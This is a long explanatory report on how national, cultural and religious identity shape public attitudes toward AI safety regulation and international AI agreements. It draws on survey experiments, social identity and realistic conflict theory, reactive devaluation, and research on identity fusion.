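# How national and cultural identity shape attitudes toward AI safety and cooperation

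## The question, the terms and the rival explanations

People in different countries give different answers when pollsters ask how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, how strictly governments should regulate it and whether countries should agree on common rules. Identity may be one reason, because people may judge AI partly as members of a nation, culture or religion, and may judge an agreement partly by who else would sign it. Evidence on this question comes from older research about nationalism, trade and foreign policy and from newer surveys about AI.

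In a December 2025 survey experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked about 14,000 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Some proposals called for national rules, others for rules that many countries would agree on. Making the rules international raised support by 7 percentage points in South Africa and by 3 to 5 points in India, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. It lowered support by 4 points in China and made no measurable difference in the United States. These effects are modest, since whether a proposal put safety or innovation first mattered about four times as much on average.

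China and the United States are also the two leading AI powers, so their citizens may see less to gain from common limits. They may instead be more nationalist, hear different things about AI, or understand the word "international" differently. Telling these explanations apart requires clear definitions, because researchers have used the same words for different things.

### The identity terms

Many standard questions come from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of survey institutes that asked about national identity in 1995, 2003 and 2013. The first three sample items below use ISSP wording, and the last paraphrases Lundgren and Tallberg's question.

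| Term | Meaning | Sample survey item |
|---|---|---|
| National identity | The sense of belonging to a nation and the content a person gives to that belonging | "How close do you feel to [country]?" |
| Patriotism | Attachment to one's own country, without any claim about other countries | "How proud are you of being [nationality]?" |
| Nationalism | The belief that one's own country is superior to others or should dominate them | "Generally speaking, [country] is a better country than most other countries" |
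| Internationalism | Willingness to solve shared problems with other countries even at some cost to national sovereignty | Should [country] work with others on global problems, even if it loses some sovereignty? |

The "content" of a national identity is what a person thinks it means to belong to the nation. Two people can feel equally close to Germany while one thinks a true German needs German ancestors and the other thinks respect for German law is enough. Closeness varies in degree, up to identity fusion, the feeling that one's personal self and the group are one.

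Cultural identity is the sense of belonging to a group with a shared language, customs and outlook. The group can be smaller than a nation or span several. Religious identity is the sense of belonging to a religious community, which a person can feel strongly while believing little of its doctrine. Either can be part of a national identity, and the ISSP asks people how important speaking the nation's language or belonging to a particular religion is for being "truly" a member of the nation.

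Patriotism and nationalism overlap only partly. Conover and Feldman, in *Measuring Patriotism and Nationalism*, found a correlation of .30 between them in an American pilot survey of 1987, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Almost everyone in that survey counted as patriotic (92 percent were "extremely" or "very" proud to be American), while opinion on the nationalist statements was divided. Huddy and Del Ponte (2019), in *National Identity, Pride, and Chauvinism*, found a somewhat higher correlation, .43, in ISSP data from ten European countries. They measured pride in national achievements, which is close to patriotism, and "national chauvinism", their name for nationalism.

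The distinction matters because the two attachments can be linked to opposite attitudes. In the European data, people with more national pride were more favourable to globalization, while people with more chauvinism were less favourable. It is uncertain how far this result applies to AI agreements, because one of the measures behind it combines a statement about letting international bodies enforce solutions to problems such as pollution with statements about foreign films, imports and land sales.

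Patriotism also does not always go with openness. Among Conover and Feldman's respondents, both patriots and nationalists took a tougher line on cooperating with the Soviet Union. This may be partly because the patriotism scale included anger at flag burning. Huddy and Del Ponte warn that pride becomes more divisive when researchers define it by such displays of loyalty. The result may also reflect what people thought their country stood for. Huddy and Del Ponte expected proud Europeans to favour openness because European norms and policies of the period favoured it. Proud Americans in the last years of the Cold War had different national norms to follow.

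Labels are therefore an unreliable guide to what a study measured. Mader and Mußotter (2025), in *Can Social Identity Theory Address the Measurement Tangle in Survey-Based National Identity*, point out that researchers have used the question "How proud are you of being [nationality]?" to measure patriotism, nationalism, and national pride as a separate concept. The table above assigns it to patriotism, but a study of "nationalism and AI" may have used the same question, so readers should check the wording before believing the study's claims.

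National identity is also more than a stand-in for conservatism, at least in the United States. In *American Patriotism, National Identity, and Political Involvement*, Huddy and Khatib (2007) found that a sense of belonging to the nation is distinct from other kinds of national attachment. This sense of belonging was unrelated to ideology or party in their samples, as Mader et al. (2018) note in *How Political Are National Identities*, whereas conservative students were more inclined to uncritical loyalty.

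Research on foreign policy attitudes, including *Taking Foreign Policy Personally* (2023), separates cooperative internationalism, a readiness to work with other countries, from militant internationalism, a readiness to use force abroad. This report uses "internationalism" to mean only the cooperative kind, because someone who wants their country deeply involved in the world may still want it to beat every other country at AI.

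### What "safety" and "cooperation" mean in a survey

To specialists, AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Survey respondents may be thinking of more familiar harms. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the "safety" option would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms", and the alternative would strengthen innovation. The experiment first described harms that included lost jobs, biased policing and weapons that operate with little human oversight. Respondents who chose safety could have been worried about any of these.

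Survey results for the same public also vary with the question asked. Chinese and British respondents agreed almost equally that AI requires regulation (5.6 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale). When they had to choose between proposals, a safety objective raised support by 22 points in the United Kingdom and by about 1 point in China, too little to distinguish from chance. Treating agreement with regulation as concern for safety would hide this difference between the two publics.

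"Cooperation" is an even looser term. It can mean joint rules, shared safety standards, exchange of information or mutual limits on what each country builds. Lundgren and Tallberg described their international option as rules that many countries agree on. They did not say which countries would take part, who would check compliance or what a country would give up. A German who likes that option might still oppose a treaty with China. The Cold War questions were more demanding because they named the rival.

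### Four explanations of a national difference

If identity explains the contrast between countries, it should also explain differences within them. Americans with strongly nationalist views should resist international AI rules more than other Americans with the same income, education and knowledge of AI. The gap between countries should also shrink when researchers compare people with similar attachments. Lundgren and Tallberg did find that respondents with internationalist attitudes preferred international AI rules, while respondents without those attitudes had essentially no preference. But this is limited support for the identity explanation, because agreeing that your country should work with others at some cost to sovereignty is already close to preferring international rules for AI. The survey also included a question about whether people consider themselves citizens of their country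 or of the world, which is closer to identity, but the published subgroup results are not broken down by that question.

Lundgren and Tallberg lean toward material interest as the explanation. A country that leads in AI has more to lose from limits, and they compare the Chinese and American results with findings from trade and environmental politics, where opinion follows a country's competitive position. The clearest evidence for this account would be change over time. Public support for international limits should rise as a country falls behind and fall as it catches up. A single survey cannot show such change, and the results of this one are mixed. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for AI in warfare, where a leading power presumably gives up most by accepting limits. Competitive position alone does not explain why Americans, whose country is in a similar position, had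 no clear preference even in that area.

It also matters whose interest is at stake. Bechtel, Hainmueller and Margalit (2014) examined German opinion on the European Union's financial bailouts in 2012, using many measures of people's economic circumstances, and found that personal economic interest explained little of the variation. People may still have judged the bailouts by what was good for Germany. Interest could explain attitudes to AI in the same way, with citizens defending what they take to be the national interest even if they never expect to earn anything from AI. This explanation partly overlaps with identity, because a person has to care about the nation before its losses matter to them.

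A third possibility is that publics have heard different things. News coverage and official statements may differ in how they describe AI's risks, a rival's progress or the record of international bodies. This explanation is more plausible if the gap narrows among people with the same information, or if a randomly assigned news story moves answers in the direction of the coverage. Lundgren and Tallberg gave everyone the same short account of benefits and risks, which removes some differences in what people had in mind but cannot undo the effects of years of news. They also asked three factual questions, and respondents who knew more preferred safety about as much as the rest. But the questions concerned face recognition, the name of an AI company and deepfakes, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of information on rivals.

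Part of the difference may also come from the questionnaire. Translations vary, and people in some countries are more inclined than others to agree with any statement they are given. In *National Pride*, a comparison across countries, agreement meant more pride on every item but one, and that item caused more trouble in the Philippines, Ireland, New Zealand and Canada than elsewhere. Researchers can test for such effects by rewording a question without changing its substance, or by comparing two ways of answering. Chinese respondents in the AI experiment rated every proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did, probably because of how they tend to use the rating scale. That habit cannot explain their preference for national rules, which came from a forced choice between two proposals, but a different understanding of "international" could.

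The context of a question can affect answers as much as its wording. Respondents answered about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. Their preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger on the last topic than on the first, a difference nearly as large as the average preference across the whole experiment, 2.9 points. Because the order was random in every country, this effect does not explain why China differs from Brazil, but it is a reason not to conclude much from a gap of two or three points between two separate surveys.

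These explanations can be true together. They can also feed one another, as when a government's account of a foreign threat strengthens national feeling.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A correlation between internationalism and support for AI agreements would not show which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Gorman and Seguin report that most studies trace cooperative internationalism to wealth, education, city life and a country's place in global networks. They dispute that view, but if it is even partly right, these material circumstances may explain part of the correlation.

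Statisticians try to deal with this by holding other factors constant. In Conover and Feldman's survey, nationalism had a correlation of .15 with seeing the Soviet Union as a threat, but the association fell to .01 after they took account of patriotism, militarism, party, ideology and background. The association for patriotism fell from .27 to .17 and remained statistically significant. The drop for nationalism doesn't prove that it has no effect. If nationalism makes people more militaristic, and militarism makes them fear the Soviet Union, then holding militarism constant hides a real effect.

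A randomized survey experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random what each respondent sees. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers comes from what they saw. Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which the features of each proposal vary at random, and this justifies the claim that the international label itself affected respondents' choices. But researchers can't assign nationality at random. To explain why the Chinese public responds differently from the Brazilian one, the experiment offers only a comparison of seven countries that differ in wealth, regime and much else. To test identity directly, an experimenter has to vary something related to it, for instance by reminding half the respondents of their nationality, or by describing AI development as a race against a named country. Even then, the result concerns answers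 given minutes later, with no consequences for the respondent.

In a case study, a researcher follows one decision closely, such as a government's refusal to sign an AI agreement, using documents, interviews and the order of events. This can show which arguments officials used in private and whether a supposed cause came before its effect. If a government rejected an agreement before any nationalist campaign began, the campaign did not cause the rejection. But researchers cannot tell from one case how often the same thing happens elsewhere, and officials have reasons to present a decision made for advantage as one based on values, or the reverse.

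### From individuals to states

A finding about individuals does not automatically hold for their governments. Even if nationalist citizens in every country oppose AI agreements more than their compatriots do, more nationalist countries would not necessarily sign fewer agreements. A state's position results from bargaining among leaders, ministries, legislators and companies. Public opinion is only one of the pressures on them, and perhaps a weak one, since few people vote on AI.

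Lundgren and Tallberg describe US policy, for example, as favouring innovation, market-led governance and national flexibility, yet a safety objective made American respondents 17 points more likely to choose a proposal. Decision-makers may also think differently from the public. Across the seven countries, well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than people with none of these advantages, although the two groups did not differ measurably in their preference between national and international rules. These respondents are an imperfect guide to ministers, who also have intelligence briefings and a coalition to hold together.

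Relations between states can also shape their decisions on AI. A leader who personally wants limits on AI may refuse them because no one can verify that the other side will comply, and one who distrusts a rival may sign an agreement because the alternative looks worse. An observer can infer little from either decision about the identity of the leader or of the voters at home.

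## How belonging to a group can produce rivalry with other groups

A person can feel attached to a country without wanting other countries to do worse. Psychologists have two main accounts of how attachment turns into rivalry. Social identity theory explains it by people's wish to think well of their own groups, while realistic conflict theory explains it by competition over things that two groups both want. The theories lead to different expectations about an AI agreement that would benefit both sides. Under social identity theory, people may reject the agreement simply because a rival would benefit more.

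### From membership to comparison

Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, define a group as people who see themselves as members, care to some extent about belonging, and roughly agree on how good a group it is. Members need not share a goal or meet each other, so a nation counts as a group even though most of its citizens are strangers.

Their theory has four steps. People first sort themselves and others into categories, such as Indians and Pakistanis (categorization). They then take one of these categories as part of who they are (identification). To judge how good their group is, they compare it with another group (comparison). Finally, because the result reflects on them, they look for a difference in their group's favour and may act to create or protect one. If their group compares badly, they can try to leave it or raise its standing. Few people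 can easily leave their nation. Tajfel and Turner expect people who see no way out of a group to act more as members of it and less as individuals.

The theory predicts rivalry only when people see their group as part of who they are, the groups differ on something both value, and the other group seems worth comparing with. An American who cares about the country's lead in AI may therefore watch Chinese progress closely and pay no attention to Portugal's. This would fit the Chinese and American results in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, although material interest could also explain them.

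Self-categorization theory, which Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, addresses which identity is active at a given moment. A woman can think of herself as an individual, an engineer, a Korean or a human being. She is more likely to use an identity that comes readily to mind, for instance because a news story has just mentioned it. She is also more likely to use one with good fit, which means that she sees larger differences between people in different categories than between people in the same one.

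Suppose four people rate mandatory safety tests for AI from 0 to 10. An American engineer gives 8, a Chinese engineer 7, an American official 3 and a Chinese official 2. If we sort them by profession, the average difference between the categories is 5 points and the average difference within them is 1. If we sort them by nationality, the figures are 3 and 5. Profession fits better, so the theory predicts that the four will see one another as engineers and officials. If they instead discussed which country should lead in AI, the two Americans might agree with each other and disagree with the two Chinese participants, and nationality would then fit better.

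A survey question, like a change of subject, can shift which identity a person answers from. A respondent may answer a question about AI in hospitals as a patient and a question about beating China as an American, without having changed any opinion. The theory also predicts that personal concerns will matter less when a group identity takes over, which is one way it differs from accounts of identity fusion.

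### The minimal-group experiment

Hostility between real nations could come from old injuries or present interests. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), by Henri Tajfel and colleagues, describes an experiment designed to exclude both. The researchers divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups on a trivial basis, such as a supposed preference for one of two abstract painters. Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, awarding small sums of money to pairs of other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award anything to himself, and nobody would learn what he had chosen.

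Each page offered a row of paired amounts. In one well-known row, the boy's own group could receive any whole number from 7 to 19. Every extra point for his group brought two extra points for the other group, whose amounts ran from 1 to 25. These are five of the thirteen options:

| Choice | Own group | Other group | Own group's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lead | 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
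| Moderate lead | 10 | 7 | +3 | 17 |
| Small lead | 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| Equal shares | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Most for own group | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

A boy who only wanted his group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 points for his own group and 25 for the other. That choice also takes the most money from the experimenters. If he chooses 7 and 1 instead, his group leads by 6 points but gives up 12 of the 19 it could have had. Compared with equal shares, the group gives up one point for each point of lead.

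The researchers could separate these motives by swapping the rows, so that the boy's own group received the amounts from 1 to 25. The right-hand option then gives his group 25 and the other group 19, which is both the most money his group can get and its largest lead. A boy who cares only about his group's earnings chooses the right-hand end both times, while one who cares about the lead switches ends.

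The boys' attempt to achieve the largest difference between the groups had the clearest effect on their choices, even where it cost their own group money. Their own group's profit also had an effect, but the total for both groups had no significant effect. Tajfel and Turner describe fairness as another influential motive, and choices tended to fall between the equal split and the extreme of 7 and 1, around options such as 12 and 11.

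Later experiments, which Tajfel and Turner summarize, ruled out some simpler explanations. Billig and Tajfel got the same result when they told participants that the groups were random, so the boys' favouritism could not be explained by a belief that their group shared their taste. Turner and Brown tested whether it mattered who the other group was by asking children to divide payments large enough for them to care about. The most influential strategy was again to make the gap between the groups' payments as large as possible. When the children could choose between favouritism and fairness, they were less fair to a group whose performance they could compare with their own than to a group whose performance they could not compare.

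Another objection is that mentioning groups told participants what the experimenters expected of them. Tajfel and Turner reply that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did sometimes went against it. They add that participants could equally have guessed that the experimenters wanted fairness, or cooperation to get the most money, so the objection does not explain why a mere hint would produce competition so easily. This is a reasonable answer, but it does not show that participants competed because they wanted a favourable self-image. People may instead expect better treatment from members of their own group and treat them well in return.

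### The same choice with an AI safety standard

Two countries considering a joint AI safety standard can face a similar choice. If the numbers in the table represent the benefits each country would get from safer and more trusted AI systems, the leading country gets 7 and its rival gets 1 without a standard. With a full standard, which includes sharing test methods, the leader gets 19 and the rival gets 25, because the rival has more to learn. A citizen of the leading country who cares about the country's own benefit should accept the standard, while one who cares about the lead should refuse it, giving up 12 points of benefit to keep a lead of 6.

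However, a refusal would not prove that social identity was at work. The schoolboys could not use their points against one another, but a country could turn a technical advantage into military or economic power. A citizen with no wish for national superiority could therefore refuse the standard because the rival's relative gain might later become a real loss for their own country.

A researcher could separate the wish to stay ahead of a rival group from concern about security by varying whether the rival can use its gain against the leader. Sharing a method for finding errors in medical software carries little military risk, while sharing a method for testing cyber weapons may carry a lot. If people oppose sharing both methods equally because the rival gains more, the wish to stay ahead becomes a more plausible explanation. If they oppose sharing only the cyber weapons method, concern about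 security is enough to explain their answers.

### Competition over real stakes

Realistic conflict theory begins with security and economic stakes. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif argued that groups become hostile when one can get what it wants only at the other's expense. In this theory, hostility then strengthens attachment to the in-group, whereas in social identity theory attachment comes before hostility.

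Sherif studied rivalry between groups at boys' summer camps. In the best-known study, held in Oklahoma in 1954, he put two groups into a tournament for prizes that only one could win. The groups soon began insulting each other and raiding each other's cabins. The researchers later created problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply, and hostility declined as the boys worked together. In some of Sherif's studies, the researchers placed boys who had already become friends in opposing groups, and these friendships broke down easily.

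Tajfel and Turner accept that this theory has strong support and present their own as a supplement to it. The minimal-group results show that people can favour their own group without a conflict of interest. Real conflicts may still matter, and a camp tournament resembles international competition more closely than filling in an anonymous booklet does.

Realistic conflict theory explains the attitudes of groups at the bottom of a hierarchy less well. It predicts that unequal resources will make disadvantaged groups resent the groups above them, but Tajfel and Turner cite older research in which Black Americans, French Canadians and Maori in New Zealand often viewed the dominant group favourably and their own group less so. By the 1970s, newer studies found a positive group identity, often along with new political demands, even though material deprivation had in many cases lessened. Tajfel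 and Turner conclude that inequality produces conflict once the lower-ranked group stops accepting the ranking.

For countries, this would mean that how strongly a public resents a technological gap depends on more than the gap's size. A public that regards second place as normal may care less about catching up than one that finds it humiliating. The theories also differ on what happens after one side wins. Losing a contest over real stakes should make a group hostile to the winner, because it has lost something it wanted, but a group that loses a contest over standing may accept the result if it thinks the contest was fair. A country that blames its position in AI on a rival's trade restrictions would have reasons for hostility under both theories.

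### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

An agreement that helps both sides has a better chance if rivalry comes mainly from a wish to help insiders than if it comes from a wish to see outsiders lose. To examine this, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu pooled many earlier experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. In these experiments, people could give something up to benefit someone else. They cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium difference. If the decisions about each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider roughly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

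The gap was 0.19 in situations such as the dictator game, where one person divides money and the other has no say, and 0.42 where each person's result depended on what others did. Favouritism was also stronger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did. This supports the idea that people favour insiders partly because they expect cooperation in return. Mutual limits on AI resemble the situations with the larger gap, since one country's restraint is worth much less if the other carries on. People could therefore distrust a rival country because of how they expect it to behave, even if they have no need to feel superior to it.

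Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also found that the gap came from favouring insiders, not from treating outsiders badly. Researchers can separate the two by also having participants deal with a stranger whose group they don't know. If participants treat outsiders about as well as this stranger, and insiders better than both, they are favouring insiders without penalizing outsiders.

Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion from a single experiment in many countries, reported in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*. Participants were more motivated to trust and cooperate with the in-group than to harm the out-group. In all the societies, concern for their own reputation made people more cooperative with both groups.

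These results seem to conflict with the finding that schoolboys gave up money to keep the other group behind. The booklets may partly explain this. In the row above, the boys could put their own group ahead only by keeping the other group's payment low, while many cooperation experiments let people help an insider without taking anything from anyone else. Marilynn Brewer argued in a 1999 review that attachment to one's own group and hostility to others have separate origins. She thought attachment was more likely to turn into hostility when groups compete for the same resources, feel threatened by each other or have leaders who exploit their differences. Relations between rival AI powers can meet all of these conditions, so the mild favouritism seen in the laboratory may understate how strongly people react to an agreement between them.

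Favouritism can also block cooperation even when there is no hostility. A legislator who thinks public money should first protect people at home may vote against paying for safety tests abroad, even if those tests would reduce the risk for everyone.

### How people judge a rival country and its proposals

Political scientists have adapted these ideas to relations between countries. In Richard Herrmann's image theory, people form a simplified picture of another country by judging whether its goals threaten or match their own country's, how powerful it is by comparison, and whether its culture seems equal or inferior. A country with threatening goals, similar power and a culture seen as equal fits the image of an enemy. The same country fits the image of an ally if its goals are compatible. A weaker country fits the image of a colony if its culture seems inferior and it offers something to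 gain.

Once people hold such an image, they tend to fill in missing facts to match it. In experiments published in 1997, Herrmann and three colleagues gave American students descriptions containing only some parts of an image, and the students tended to infer other parts that fitted. Someone with an enemy image of China might read a Chinese proposal for AI safety rules as a plan to slow American companies down, but see the same proposal from Canada as ordinary caution. The experiments support this filling-in process but provide less evidence about where the image comes from, since two of its ingredients, power and conflicting goals, can be accurate descriptions of a country's strategic position. Image theory combines identity and interest, so researchers cannot separate their effects using the theory alone.

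In 1988, Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described a related effect they called reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal when they believe an opponent made it. In an early experiment, Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed. The figure was 80 percent when they were told it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent when they were told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

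If the analysts count as a neutral source, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's took away 36, so the penalty for the rival was much larger than the bonus for the home side, unlike in the meta-analysis. Some of the penalty may have been sensible, because most pedestrians could not work out how an arms agreement would affect the military balance, and they could reasonably assume that Gorbachev would not propose cuts that harmed the Soviet Union. A proposal's source is more informative to people who understand less of the proposal itself. This matters for technical rules on AI, which few voters can evaluate on their own.

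*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports that Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis lower when they believed it came from the Palestinians than when they believed it came from their own government. In a second study, Arab citizens of Israel and Jewish "hawks" thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks shared a nationality with that government, so the out-group can be a political camp within one's own country. An American who distrusts the president's party may likewise devalue an AI agreement with China because of who negotiated it for the United States.

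People may also judge an agreement by who appears to have lost. In a survey experiment reported in *Concessions for Concessions Sake*, a representative sample of Jewish Israelis considered a peace settlement with fixed terms. Their approval depended strongly on whether the settlement was described as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis or for the Palestinians. The study links this preference to public indignation, which hostile rhetoric or an opponent's past conduct can provoke. Because the terms were the same, the respondents had nothing material to gain from the Palestinians' defeat. This result resembles the schoolboys' choice of 7 and 1 more closely than the nuclear experiment does, although respondents could still have taken a Palestinian defeat as a sign that their own side would do better in later negotiations.

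Both effects matter for interpreting polls about AI agreements, because questions like Lundgren and Tallberg's don't name a country as the sponsor or the loser. The support these polls measure could fall if a rival government proposed the rules or politicians described them as a surrender.

### Whether the kind of nationalism matters

Social identity theory does not specify what people think membership in their nation requires of them. In *Nationalisms in International Politics* (2022), Powers distinguishes nationalisms built on unity, in which compatriots see themselves as a single, uniform whole, from nationalisms built on equality, in which they see one another as peers who owe each other equal treatment. Powers uses "nationalism" to mean a commitment to the nation and the norms that come with it, so a nationalist in her sense need not believe that the nation is superior.

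Powers expects people to carry these norms into foreign policy. Someone who values sameness at home has little basis for a relationship with foreigners, who are different by definition, and is more likely to support the use of force. Someone who values fair exchange between equals can apply the same standard to another country. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, she tested the theory in original survey experiments with Americans and in large surveys from European Union member states. She concludes that unity-based nationalism tends toward militarism and that equality-based nationalism can encourage cooperation. This suggests that equality-minded nationalists might accept limits on AI if a rival accepted the same ones, but reject an agreement that bound their own country more tightly.

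The reviewer doubts that two types are enough. Powers takes her types from a psychological theory with four models of human relationships and mostly sets aside the two based on authority and on market exchange. Hierarchy seems hard to leave out of a study of international politics, where some states have far more power than others. The reviewer also finds the contrast similar to older, much-criticized divisions between "civic" and "ethnic" nationalism, and regrets that it leaves out the history that gives each nation its norms. This omission matters for comparisons between countries, because American experiments cannot establish what equality or unity means to people in China or India.

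### An experiment on identity and AI policy

Siyu Wang of Villanova University is applying to AI the idea that context activates one identity or another. Wang plans to recruit 600 to 800 people online for a trial registered in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026). Participants will first say what consequences they expect from AI. A computer will then randomly assign each person to one of three conditions. Some will identify with an economic group and reflect on related experiences, some will do the same for a cultural group, and the rest will go straight to the next stage.

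All participants then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different economic and social consequences, and this split is the main outcome. They also say how much they support policies on economic inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If identity affects how people judge AI, participants who thought about their cultural group should divide the money differently from those who thought about their economic group.

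Wang plans to finish the trial on 1 November 2026, and the registration, last updated on 6 September, contains no results. The trial can detect differences between two conditions of about 0.24 to 0.28 standard deviations, depending on how many people take part, and could easily miss a smaller effect. Detecting whether the reflection works differently across identity groups would require an effect of about half a standard deviation, which is larger than the average favouritism in the meta-analysis.

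The comparison between the economic and cultural conditions will be the most informative because both groups complete a reflection task. A difference from the third condition could come from the act of reflecting. No one in the trial is assigned to think about their nationality, and the registered outcomes do not include an agreement with a rival country. A positive result would show that an active identity can change people's priorities for dealing with AI. A test of national rivalry would need another condition in which participants think about their country and then make a choice like the one between the pairs 7/1 and 19/25.

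## Identity fusion and when it turns against outsiders

Wang's trial treats identity as something a short task can bring to mind, but some attachments run deeper. People with a fused identity feel at one with a group and make great sacrifices for it. Swann, Klein and Gómez, in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, compare defending such a group to protecting one's own arm or leg. Swann and Gómez began working on the idea in 2005, after the 2001 attacks on New York and Washington and the 2004 Madrid train bombings, to explain why people kill and die for a group. Later studies have also linked fusion to trust in outsiders. A citizen fused with their country could therefore fiercely oppose an AI agreement with a rival, or support it.

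### A personal self that works for the group

The personal self consists of the qualities a person has as an individual, such as being stubborn or good at mathematics. Fused people keep their personal self active when they think as group members and use these qualities for the group, whereas social identity theory predicts that they would set them aside. A software engineer fused with South Korea would see her talent as part of the country's strength and would draw strength from the country in return.

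If this is right, anything that activates the personal self should make fused people do more for the group. Researchers tested this by giving people unexpectedly flattering feedback about their personal qualities, which can be unsettling because people generally want others to see them as they see themselves. Strongly fused participants then became more willing to say that they would fight and die for their group, while weakly fused participants did not. In another study, cycling, sprinting or playing dodgeball made strongly fused students more inclined to give their own money to a group member in need. Neither the feedback nor the exercise was about the group, so these results are hard to explain if group identity displaces personal identity.

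The 2012 version of the theory had four principles. In the 2024 revision, Swann and colleagues kept only one as the theory's core.

| Principle of 2012 | Meaning | Status in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic personal self | The personal self keeps guiding what someone does, even when they act as a group member | No longer a separate principle, but still assumed |
| Identity synergy | The personal self and the group strengthen each other | The core of the theory |
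| Relational ties | Fused people feel bonds with particular members as well as with the group as a whole | Helpful but not necessary |
| Irrevocability | Someone who has fused with a group stays fused | Withdrawn, because fusion is resilient but can change |

Relational ties became optional in fusion theory because people can also fuse with a leader, a value or a brand, which has no members to feel close to. They can even fuse with a group they don't belong to. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* (Kunst, Boos and colleagues, 2018) found that left-wing Americans of European descent felt more fused with the Kurds when researchers described the Kurds as living under occupation than when they described a war between equal sides.

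National fusion is only one possible source of hostility to a rival's AI. An American fused with the United States, with democracy or with a president might oppose a Chinese AI programme. But someone fused with democracy would probably object just as much to a programme run by another authoritarian state, and someone fused with a president might accept an agreement with China because the president signed it.

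Fusion with a country also rises and falls with events. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 22,826 Spaniards in six yearly rounds. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with Spain was about 2.3 from 2017 to 2019, rose to 2.72 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and was back to 2.21 by 2022. In Ukraine, fusion with the country rose when the war began and had fallen again some months later, although the fighting continued. The researchers surveyed different people each time, and in Spain they recruited them through students and their acquaintances, so some of the change may reflect who took part. However, reminding Spaniards of the pandemic in an experiment also raised their fusion with Spain. An AI disaster that people blamed on a rival country might also temporarily raise fusion with their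 own.

### Measuring fusion

Researchers measure fusion with pictures or statements. The pictorial scale uses a small circle for the respondent and a large one for the group. In *When group grievances become personal*, for example, Spaniards chose one of five pairs of circles to describe their relationship with Spain, and only those who chose the pair with the most overlap counted as fused.

The verbal scale has seven statements, including "I am one with my country" and "I make my country strong". The latter reflects the idea that fused people give strength to the group as well as receive it. Questions about ordinary identification tend to concern what the group means to the person. For example, *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale*, which concerns a Chilean sample, includes the item "The successes of my country are my successes".

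*Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (2025) includes texts by three Americans with different scores on the verbal scale. One with the highest possible score wrote of pride in being American and in the country's heritage. Another, with a middling score, wrote, "My relationship with America is that I live in it." The third, with the lowest score, resented the country for its inequality. An ordinary patriot could equally have written what the top scorer wrote, so a high score alone does not identify a potential extremist.

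Researchers also dispute whether fusion is anything more than very strong identification. In a study with 1,000 participants, answers to fusion and identification questions formed two separate clusters, which suggests that people distinguish between the two. But the verbal fusion scale's correlations with older identification scales ranged from .23 to .56. The highest was with a scale by Mael and Ashforth, which includes a question about whether criticism of the group feels like a personal insult, as it presumably would to a fused person.

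### Fusion and extreme behaviour

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 studies with 36,880 participants. Several members of the research team had helped develop fusion theory. Across all outcomes, fusion had an average correlation of .50 with extreme attitudes or intentions in support of a group. Most of the studies examined fusion with a nation, for which the average correlation was .48.

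| Outcome | Average correlation with fusion | 95 percent confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme collective action, such as joining a violent protest | .61 | .49 to .71 | 7 |
| Fighting, dying or making sacrifices for the group | .49 | .45 to .52 | 78 |
| Hostility to outsiders | .43 | .41 to .46 | 4 |

A correlation of .43 means that fusion statistically accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in hostility, which is a lot for a single psychological measure. But only four studies measured hostility. Varmann and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether the gap between hostility and self-sacrifice is statistically significant, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain.

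Results varied widely between studies. For each of the three outcomes, more than 80 percent of the variation appeared to reflect real differences between studies rather than chance, though this estimate is rough. The country, the participants' age and the choice of scale explained little of the variation. The average may therefore not describe any one country well, especially since Spain supplied 64 of the 106 results and the United States 21. In an earlier international comparison that Swann and colleagues cite, the correlation between fusion with one's country and willingness to defend it violently was .61 in Poland but only .32 in China.

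Fusion also seemed to predict extreme attitudes better than identification did, with an average correlation of .50 compared with .37. But in unpublished studies, the two did equally well. This could be due to publication bias, if studies that find an advantage for fusion are more likely to be published. The unpublished studies may also have been of lower quality. When Varmann and colleagues looked only at the 30 studies that measured both fusion and identification, fusion again did better (.48 compared with .37), and its advantage did not differ significantly between published and unpublished studies. However, the verbal fusion scale did not significantly outperform Mael and Ashforth's identification scale, so a strongly worded question about identification may predict extreme attitudes about as well as a question about fusion.

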